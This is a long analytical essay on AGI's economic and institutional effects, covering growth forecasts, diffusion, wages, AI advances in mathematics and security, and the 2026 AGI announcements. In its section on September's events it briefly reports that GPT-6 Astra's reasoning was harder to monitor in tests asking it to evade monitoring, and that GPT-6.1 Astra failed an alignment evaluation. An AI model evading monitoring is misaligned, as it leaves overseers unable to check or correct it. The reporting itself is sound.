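Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. It puts Jones's fastest forecast for that year at 13%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's work to argue that the effect on growth will be modest over that period, even if AI improves very quickly.

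### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast makes much weaker assumptions about AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, explains it in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024). He expected AI to meaningfully affect only 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years, and assumed an average productivity gain of about 14% on those tasks. Multiplying the two figures before rounding gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

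*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* explains that the method comes from Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by roughly that part's share of the economy times the cost saving there. The theorem doesn't work for very large changes. If nine tasks in the ten-task economy became free, it would give a gain of 90% (0.9 × 100%), but output would rise at least tenfold.

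Even for small changes, the result depends heavily on the two inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Acemoglu thought that helping doctors with diagnosis would require far more reliable models than those of 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so 4.6% now looks too low as an estimate of what AI could usefully do, though it might still be about right for what firms will have changed by 2034.

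He also left out gains from better science because they might take more than ten years to arrive. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the paper, replies that the estimate would be misleading if large gains came in years 10 to 15. The estimate is also misleading if applied to AGI, since someone could accept all of Acemoglu's figures for the AI he had in mind and still expect explosive growth from AI that could do every job.

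### Why AGI might not be a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that no level of AI ability would have a sudden effect on the economy. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which unmistakably worked and changed the world almost at once. They argue that a company's announcement of AGI would not give other businesses anything specific to do in response.

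Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between technical advances, the development of useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it may need new software, new training, a different division of labour and a change in the law. Economists call these complementary changes, because the technology is worth much less without them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that steam power was not enough by itself to cause an industrial revolution, since the Romans knew of it and did not have one.

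Electrification is the usual precedent. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. In a typical factory, one steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines below. Many owners who bought a motor simply put it in the engine's place and gained little.

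The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. Factories no longer needed a shared drive shaft, so managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper single-storey buildings. But owners were reluctant to replace old buildings that still made money. By the end of the 1920s, electric motors supplied more than three-quarters of factory power.

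Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey also cited electrification as a reason to expect little change in growth. But slow adoption can't by itself keep growth at ordinary rates if the eventual gain is large enough. The table shows three gains from the ten-task example spread evenly over different periods, excluding growth from any other source.

| Total gain in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
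|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (elasticity 0.3, workers stay) | 10% a year | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10-fold (elasticity 0.5, workers stay) | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| 100-fold (elasticity 0.5, workers move) | 58% | 26% | 12% |

If a hundredfold gain took four decades, as electrification did, growth would still average 12% a year, a rate no rich country has ever sustained for that long. Anyone who expects ordinary growth from AI that can do nearly everything must therefore believe in severe bottlenecks as well as slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor believe in both, and they expect the weakest sector to hold back long-term growth.

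### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

A sufficiently capable AI could help redesign the firm that adopts it, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. It could study how the staff work, rewrite old software, train employees and run trials of a new system. If adapting to AI is mostly skilled mental work, AI could do much of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. They expect that developers will have to adapt AI separately to each kind of work. The strength of this objection depends on how AGI is defined. A model that answers questions in many subjects, which is enough to count as AGI for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, may not be much use for reorganising an insurance company. METR's definition requires expert performance on projects lasting months, which would include that reorganisation. Even an AI that met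 this definition would still need permission, and a works council or a regulator may not decide any faster because the proposal arrived sooner.

New firms could also avoid much of the delay. In 1900, existing factory owners had buildings designed around a drive shaft, but someone building a new factory could design it for electric motors. Similarly, a new accounting firm could use AI for nearly everything from its first day and take customers from older firms that were still working out how to change. This is easiest to imagine for businesses that need little equipment. A new AI-run hospital would still need a building, operating theatres, a licence and someone legally liable when a treatment went wrong.

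Software can spread much faster than machinery. A manufacturer had to make, deliver and install every motor, while an AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day. But the model still needs chips and electricity. In Restrepo's account, when computing power is plentiful, firms adopt AI for a task as soon as someone works out how to automate it, and jobs can disappear suddenly. When it is scarce, firms wait until automation is worth the cost, and the change is gradual.

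Governments could also slow adoption, for example by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this would hold growth down for decades, because the profits from ignoring such rules would be so large. They cite Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s, and Britain had given up the bans by the 1840s. But that example concerns knowledge leaving a country, and a hospital that illegally replaced its doctors would be much easier to catch than a smuggler.

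### What to watch for

Growth figures are a poor early test because several of the economic models predict almost the same growth for years. Individual firms and industries would provide more direct evidence. If new firms built around AI took over an industry within two or three years, the comparison with electrification would look much weaker. If those firms still took decades to overtake older firms that had the same AI models, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a strong case.

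It would also help to know whether the work left to people keeps shrinking after a firm adopts AI. If it does, the bottlenecks are temporary. If firms instead automate 80% of a process and then make no progress for ten years, even with much better models, Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation would be more believable.

The share of income that goes to computers is another useful sign. It tends to fall when machines get cheaper at the tasks they already do, and to rise when they take over new ones. If the share rose for a long time while computing kept getting cheaper, that would suggest AI was taking over new tasks unusually fast. In Restrepo's model, the share eventually approaches 100%.

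Explosive growth would also require factories, power stations and data centres to multiply very quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu think their argument holds even if investment is delayed by a few years, but not if the stock of equipment grows much more slowly than the 30% a year they expect of the economy. China's fastest growth was about 15% in a year. Growth of 30% a year would be hard to sustain unless AI and robots could greatly shorten the time it takes to build a power station.

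### What happens to wages

If Acemoglu is right, AI will hardly affect average wages over the ten years he considers, though it could still hurt particular workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving into tasks that machines can't yet do, as they have in the past. Slow diffusion would give workers time to make that move.

Bottlenecks can greatly raise the pay of the people who work in them. In the ten-task economy, anyone employed on the tenth task earns 100 times the original wage, because their work is the only thing limiting output. This is true whether one worker does the task or all ten do. But if the other nine can't retrain, they earn nothing, because machines do their old jobs for free. Rising pay for nurses and electricians alongside falling pay for office workers would fit this pattern.

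Once AI can do the tenth task too, nobody will pay a person more for it than the machine costs. If the computing power to replace an accountant costs $30,000 a year, the accountant can't earn much more than $30,000, however rich the economy becomes. Restrepo shows that if firms automate a group of workers' last remaining task as soon as they can, those workers' wages drop suddenly. This could happen to translators and plumbers many years apart, so workers might face a series of thresholds even if the economy as a whole had none.

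Total wages would not necessarily fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up an area without AI and produce what they produced before, so competitive employers could not pay workers less than that in total. The argument is weaker if people need scarce land and energy, because workers in the area without AI would have to outbid data centres for both. It also applies only to total wages, so an accountant could lose most of their income while a care worker's pay doubled.

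Wages would still become a tiny part of the economy. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 and total wages from 60 to 80, workers would be better off on average, but their share of income would fall from 60% to 8%. Most of the rest would go to whoever owned the computers. Restrepo suggests taxing that income to pay for a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

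## What has already changed, and how suddenly

The economic models mostly describe a world in which machines can do nearly all work. The AI systems of 2026 can't do that, and the best of them still fall short of several definitions of AGI. But they have transformed research mathematics in about six months, and software makers now disclose security flaws at several times the old rate. Most other work has changed much less.

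### Mathematics in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open mathematical problems by how often research papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The record for any earlier year was four, so the recent pace was 16 times the previous best.

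The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced it on 20 November after working with the company's internal Claude models. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article about young mathematicians losing heart, says the work took about six weeks. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and members of the Lean community have independently confirmed that it passes. A month earlier, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050.

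On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one that went part of the way to the Riemann hypothesis. It shows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For over a century, mathematicians had been able to prove only much weaker bounds. The full hypothesis reduces the exponent to 1/2, and that bound followed within seven weeks. If x is 10⁸⁰, the largest possible error falls from about 10⁷⁰ to about 10⁴⁰, ignoring smaller factors.

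The evidence had looked much weaker in August, when *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) covered five well-known lists of open problems and found only three problems that people had solved with AI that year. It called this weak evidence of acceleration. The Riemann hypothesis is on three of those lists.

### How far to trust the counts

Counting mentions in papers measures how famous a problem is, so an old problem with a memorable name in a crowded field will rank above one that matters more to a small group of specialists. djbinder's count also doesn't measure what AI can do alone, because people solved some of the recent problems with heavy AI assistance.

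Some lists have a worse defect: their "open" problems may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old. Huxiu recounts that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then deleted the post when Bloom objected that the model had only found published solutions. Old solutions are much less likely to have inflated the count of 32, since specialists would usually know if someone had already solved one of the hundred most-discussed problems in mathematics.

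OpenAI's release also covers only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave its model, or 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them raises the cost to between $1,100 and $11,000 for each of the 372 results, which is still less than a postdoctoral researcher earns in a few months.

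About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others in the first few days, which is normal in advanced mathematics. A certificate rules out a faulty step, but someone still has to check that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. This is easy for the result on primes, because the statement is only nine lines long.

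Two separate counts suggest that counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, are a minority of AI results, despite the suspicion that AI mainly finds them. Counterexamples made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's release. In djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

### Results that nobody has read

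The effects of these theorems outside mathematics are harder to identify. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some to become useful once people understand the ideas in them. Understanding a proof with 17 million lines may take a long time.

Mathematicians felt the effect at once. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses within days of the release. Tim Santens had thought the result on primes was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

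Three MIT students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, had already begun a survey about AI. They meant it only for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdocs replied. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had fallen "over the last couple of months", while 9% said it had risen. Of the respondents, 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated.

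Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so. The 70% in the title would include someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85%, so it doesn't mean that 70% will leave. The respondents were volunteers, mostly in the United States, and worried people may have been more willing to reply. But almost all of them answered before the October release, so the survey may understate how worried they are now.

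Of the respondents who described their experience of using AI for research, 55% disliked it. Yet about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for OpenAI's most expensive subscription, many because they fear falling behind. Some have stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague gives the problem to a model. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was working on and later presented an AI-generated proof.

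Universities have barely begun to adjust. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that departments can no longer treat papers as decisive evidence of ability, because a model can produce a decent result within an hour. They would give more weight to talks, oral examinations and mentoring. Journals have the more immediate problem of finding enough referees. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main online preprint archive nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, and there is no reason to think the number of willing referees grew as much.

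### Software flaws

An unrepaired flaw in widely used software can do harm, unlike an unread proof. The August analysis compared the flaws that software makers disclosed in 2025 with those disclosed in the first part of 2026. The last column adjusts for the shorter 2026 period.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
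| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI was not necessarily responsible for the whole increase. The published credits mention AI, or a company that specialises in AI security, for 42% of the cURL flaws but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. People may have used AI without saying so. Companies may also have spent more on ordinary searches because they feared AI. The extra cURL flaws were not all trivial, since the number rated above "low" severity rose from 2 to 14.

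Known attacks have increased far less. According to the security company VulnCheck, disclosed flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so some of the difference may be temporary.

AI companies have responded by restricting who can use their best models for security work. In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview so that selected organisations could secure their software before others had a similar model. It also offered up to $100 million of free use for finding and fixing flaws. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

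The seven-month jump was substantial, though small compared with what happened in mathematics, and it gave defenders little time. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-6 Astra in September, after judging that the model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. It gave a limited group of organisations access before releasing Astra to paying customers, and trained or configured the model to refuse the more advanced security tasks. In a test using security flaws from the previous three months, Astra succeeded 39% of the time and its predecessor 5.5%. The flaws were too recent for either model to have learned much about them in training, so the difference is good evidence of a rapid gain in ability.

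### The cryptography announcement

The most serious security news came on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each of the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers.

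The companies told the government first and consulted it about what to publish. They didn't name any algorithms, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. Both companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) takes this as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

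The response was quick for large institutions. The US National Security Agency had called on 2 December for an immediate move to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Even these two rich technology companies, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, will need months to replace the affected cryptography, and a hospital or a water company will probably need much longer.

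### Firms, students and robots

Outside these fields, the measured effects are smaller and their causes less certain. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI heavily were more likely than others to be hiring. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms are already replacing their workforces. It doesn't show that AI creates jobs, though, because a growing firm has more money to spend on both AI and people.

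Young workers may be doing worse. Huxiu also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below the expected level. This doesn't necessarily mean that employment fell by 19%. If analysts had expected it to grow by 10%, a 19% shortfall would mean a fall of about 11%. The figure also depends on how well they can estimate what would have happened without AI, since many other things affect the hiring of young people.

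The two findings are compatible. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, ten of them under 26. If the younger group shrinks to eight and the firm hires five experienced people, it has 3% more staff and 20% fewer employees under 26.

The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from colleges, reported in October that American undergraduate enrolment in computer science had fallen by more than 12% in a year and 18% in two. The previous year's drop was about 7%, so the decline has steepened. Newspapers have linked it to AI and to the loss of entry-level programming jobs. That is plausible, but enrolment data do not record students' reasons. Students may also be responding to what they have read about AI, whether or not the jobs have gone.

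Robots are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The company presented this as a proof of concept, and the result doesn't show how many robots do such work every day.

### Cheap checks and quick uses

One explanation for these differences is that AI changes a field quickly when people can easily check its results and use them at once, and more slowly when organisations, equipment or trust have to change first. The slower changes are consistent with research on how technologies spread. The table compares five kinds of work.

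| Work | Cheap to check? | Usable at once? | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Yes, if the proof is in Lean | By other mathematicians | Abrupt |
| Finding software flaws | Usually | Yes, by whoever maintains the software | Abrupt |
| Replacing weak cryptography | Partly | No, connected systems have to switch too | Faster plans, work unfinished |
| Improving chess and optimisation programs | Yes | Yes | None visible by August |
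| Ordinary office work | Often not | Rarely without reorganising | Small or disputed |

Nearly the same models were available for all five, so a general threshold such as AGI can't explain why mathematics changed and office work did not. The models may be better at mathematics, but easy checking would help explain that too, because it also makes models easier to train.

Stockfish, the free chess program in the fourth row, doesn't fit the pattern. It is about as easy to check as software can be. Testers play every new version 20,000 times against the same fixed opponent, and anyone can download an improvement immediately. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. By August its developers had credited a language model with only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Progress on several other optimisation problems was equally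 ordinary, even though researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five problems they tried.

*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* considers several possible reasons why optimisation has lagged behind mathematics. AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret, which is plausible for programs that train AI but much less so for a chess engine such as Stockfish. The models may be worse at optimisation. Or people may have spent far less on it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of computing for finding flaws, and OpenAI ran its model on thousands of mathematical problems, but nobody seems to have made a similar effort for Stockfish. If spending is the reason, then rapid change is possible where results are easy to check, but only if someone is willing to pay for the work. The figures also predate the autumn models. Mathematics had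 accelerated only modestly by August, so optimisation may be just a few months behind.

Mathematics fits this pattern only partly, because mathematicians can build on a checked theorem the next day. Other researchers soon cited the October result on primes. Practical uses have yet to appear, though, and most of the proofs in that release had no complete certificate. The number of solved problems rose abruptly, but the benefits to people outside mathematics may arrive as slowly as usual.

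Hiring and career choices are another exception, because they can change before the work does. A firm may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but it can stop recruiting juniors immediately. A student can choose a different degree before knowing whether the jobs will disappear, and a young mathematician can give up on academia while universities still hire by the old rules. In slow-moving fields, AI may affect who gets hired and what people study years before it affects how much anyone produces.

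## What an announcement of AGI sets off

Expectations alone can change hiring and career choices, so an announcement that AGI has arrived might have effects even if the new model is only a little better than the last one. In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the industry made such announcements within four days of each other.

### The first week of September

OpenAI's leaders had been talking since August about how close the company was to AGI. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, thought it was 80% of the way there. Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite there but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. People outside the company could not check the 80% figure because they did not know what it measured. ACS reports that Altman also dismissed AGI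 on a podcast as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

On 3 September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra. He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In an interview recorded before the launch, he had already said that the AGI era had in a sense begun, leaving open only whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold (summarised in 卜, *OpenAI总裁*). OpenAI's written announcement called Astra "a new generation of intelligence" and did not claim that it was AGI.

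A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). A year earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI's board could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) points out that he had made a similar claim in March, then called the milestone senseless on an earnings call.

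Researchers were mostly unconvinced. Toby Walsh told ACS he was confident that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra couldn't. He is probably right, since even the later GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2% of Google's easy questions wrong, though the adults who tried them did worse.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both definitions that OpenAI has used. What counts as "economically valuable work" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so a country could change the standard by paying its carers more. The other definition, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks or with which tools. Johnson concluded from the lack of a stable definition that Astra had not achieved AGI. But her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether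 Astra has achieved it.

Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is an odd reason to deny that Astra is AGI, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would satisfy most definitions. But he was presumably talking only about the work he had given it.

### What followed in September and October

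Two safety concerns raised that week apply whether or not Astra is AGI. Much of the safety debate was about the first, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked it to evade monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then gave a wider warning, which *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases. He expected AI to start improving itself within a few years and thought nobody was prepared for the consequences. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling if necessary, but that enforcing formal safety standards would take international coordination.

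The US government also changed its vocabulary, but not to AGI. On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applies to official documents and communications, and technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On the same occasion, the vice president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

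US federal agencies now have to call the AI software they already own "Super Intelligence". This undermines Helen Toner's reason for keeping the term "superintelligence", which was that it still referred to something far away. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

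POLITICO asked Altman about the new name in an interview that 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarises in Chinese. He thought it was more accurate than "artificial intelligence" but no gentler, and he expected most people to keep saying "AI". OpenAI has no plans to rename itself.

### The Microsoft clause

For almost seven years, the word AGI had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft first invested in 2019, when a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and had promised to develop AGI for everyone's benefit. The agreement gave Microsoft rights only to technology that came before AGI, so that a commercial partner would not own AGI itself. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had arrived, which the blogger natlikethat describes as a unilateral right in *Why there is no AGI*.

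In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition of AGI the previous year. OpenAI would have achieved it when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its early investors were entitled to receive. This definition seems more precise than "smarter than humans", though the two sides could still have argued over a profit forecast, because the systems only had to be able to generate that much, not to have done so already.

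By August 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was pressing OpenAI to remove the clause and had considered abandoning the negotiations. The companies announced new terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The terms also gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI's reorganised business and extended its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI.

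The clause had therefore already lost its most dramatic effect by 27 April 2026, when the companies removed it and replaced the remaining AGI conditions with fixed dates.

| Terms | Who or what would establish AGI | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would get no rights to the new technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | The same |
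| October 2025 | OpenAI, with confirmation from an expert panel | OpenAI could stop sharing revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

钛媒体 reports that under the April revision, Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, regardless of its technological progress. The total is capped, at $38 billion according to press reports, though neither company has confirmed that figure.

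By the summer of 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year, so Microsoft's 20% share came to about $8 billion. If the October terms had still applied, and experts had disagreed over whether AGI arrived in September or the following March, about $4 billion would have depended on whose definition was used.

OpenAI's board was a poor judge of whether the company had reached AGI, since declaring it could have saved the company money. Microsoft was building data centres that would take years to pay for themselves, relying on rights that the board could cut short. The clause even affected research. Fortune cites a report in Wired that OpenAI staff debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder to declare AGI later.

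An independent panel would have reduced the conflict of interest, but the term "AGI" would still have been vague. If OpenAI had asked a panel to rule on whether Astra was AGI, the members would first have had to choose a definition. They could have said yes under Chollet's definition, but would almost certainly have said no under the charter's. Either company could then have complained that the panel had chosen the wrong definition.

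Using a calendar date, 2032, avoids the need to agree about intelligence, but it also defeats the purpose of the clause. If OpenAI builds something far beyond human ability in 2029, Microsoft will still have a licence to it. OpenAI's founders had wanted to prevent this, but the nonprofit that controls OpenAI may still restrict how anyone uses the system.

### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

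OpenAI has never publicly applied the promise, although the suggested trigger no longer looks remote. OpenAI's executives expected to have AGI internally by the end of 2026. Anyone who shared their optimism should have given a close competitor a better-than-even chance of building it by 2028. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and its models have outperformed OpenAI's on several tests.

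OpenAI could use the words "value-aligned" to avoid keeping its promise. In the POLITICO interview, Altman said that OpenAI and Anthropic disagree deeply about whether to put the technology in ordinary people's hands. He said Anthropic wants one laboratory in San Francisco to control the technology and distribute its benefits, which he finds completely unacceptable. Anthropic would surely dispute that description, but OpenAI decides who counts as value-aligned, who is close to AGI, and who got there first. If Brockman is right that OpenAI already has AGI, no rival can reach it before OpenAI does, so the promise has expired without being used.

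### What laws measure instead

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by using thresholds that are easier to measure. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

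Developers can estimate this number before they start. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵, operations. That is above Europe's threshold and below California's. Later reinforcement learning would add to the total.

But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and it gets rougher every year. If the amount needed to reach a given level falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues very tentatively estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. Within two years a developer could build an equally capable model without crossing either line. This is already a problem in California. By Kaplan's account, most of the 2026 Claude models fell below the state's line,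 including some that advanced the frontier.

SB 53 also uses revenue, giving extra duties to developers of frontier models that take in more than $500 million a year. They must, for example, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue is easy to check, and the rule spares small companies the paperwork. But a small company could still build a dangerous model, particularly as the cost of building one falls. Altman favours testing and restrictions at the frontier but opposes licences for models a generation or two behind it, even if some bad things happen as a result.

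### A threshold that OpenAI did reach

The companies' own safety frameworks rely more on specific dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" for areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Anthropic's policy includes the doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company may already have reached. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

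Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. Without its production safeguards, it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened web browsers. In one test meant to involve known flaws, it found and used two that nobody had reported, and OpenAI began informing the software's maintainers.

This judgement had consequences that "Welcome to the AGI era" did not. OpenAI had already slowed the release for more safety testing. The public version refuses to write demonstration attacks, and automated monitors check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task midway. OpenAI admits that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including by people defending their own systems. The company accepted these drawbacks because the model had crossed a threshold that it had described in advance.

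OpenAI also wrote the framework, ran most of the tests and judged the result. No public authority had to approve Astra, although it was better at hacking than any model OpenAI had released before. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the review was voluntary and expressly did not amount to clearance. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

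A company can still enforce its own rules after an announcement of AGI. Customers heard in September that AGI had arrived, but by mid-October OpenAI had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed an internal alignment evaluation. That evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, which is a much narrower question than whether it is AGI.

### Does the word move anything?

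The September episode fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that an announcement of AGI gives nobody anything specific to do. Brockman's statement changed no contract and triggered no legal duty. Siegler, who was disappointed by how flippantly OpenAI made the statement, also expected nothing to change overnight.

The opposing view is that the word matters because people respond to it. Musser writes that the term has "steered trillions of dollars in investment". 钛媒体 describes how this might work: advanced systems need computing power, which requires capital, and investors give capital to whoever seems closest to AGI. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing and was hoping for a valuation near $1 trillion, so it had a reason to seem close.

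The prospect of AGI has plainly attracted a lot of money, but it is less clear what the announcement of its arrival added. Investors seem to have cared more about customers than about which companies used the term. In May, Anthropic, whose chief executive avoids it, raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, more than OpenAI's latest valuation. By the end of July, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's $40 billion.

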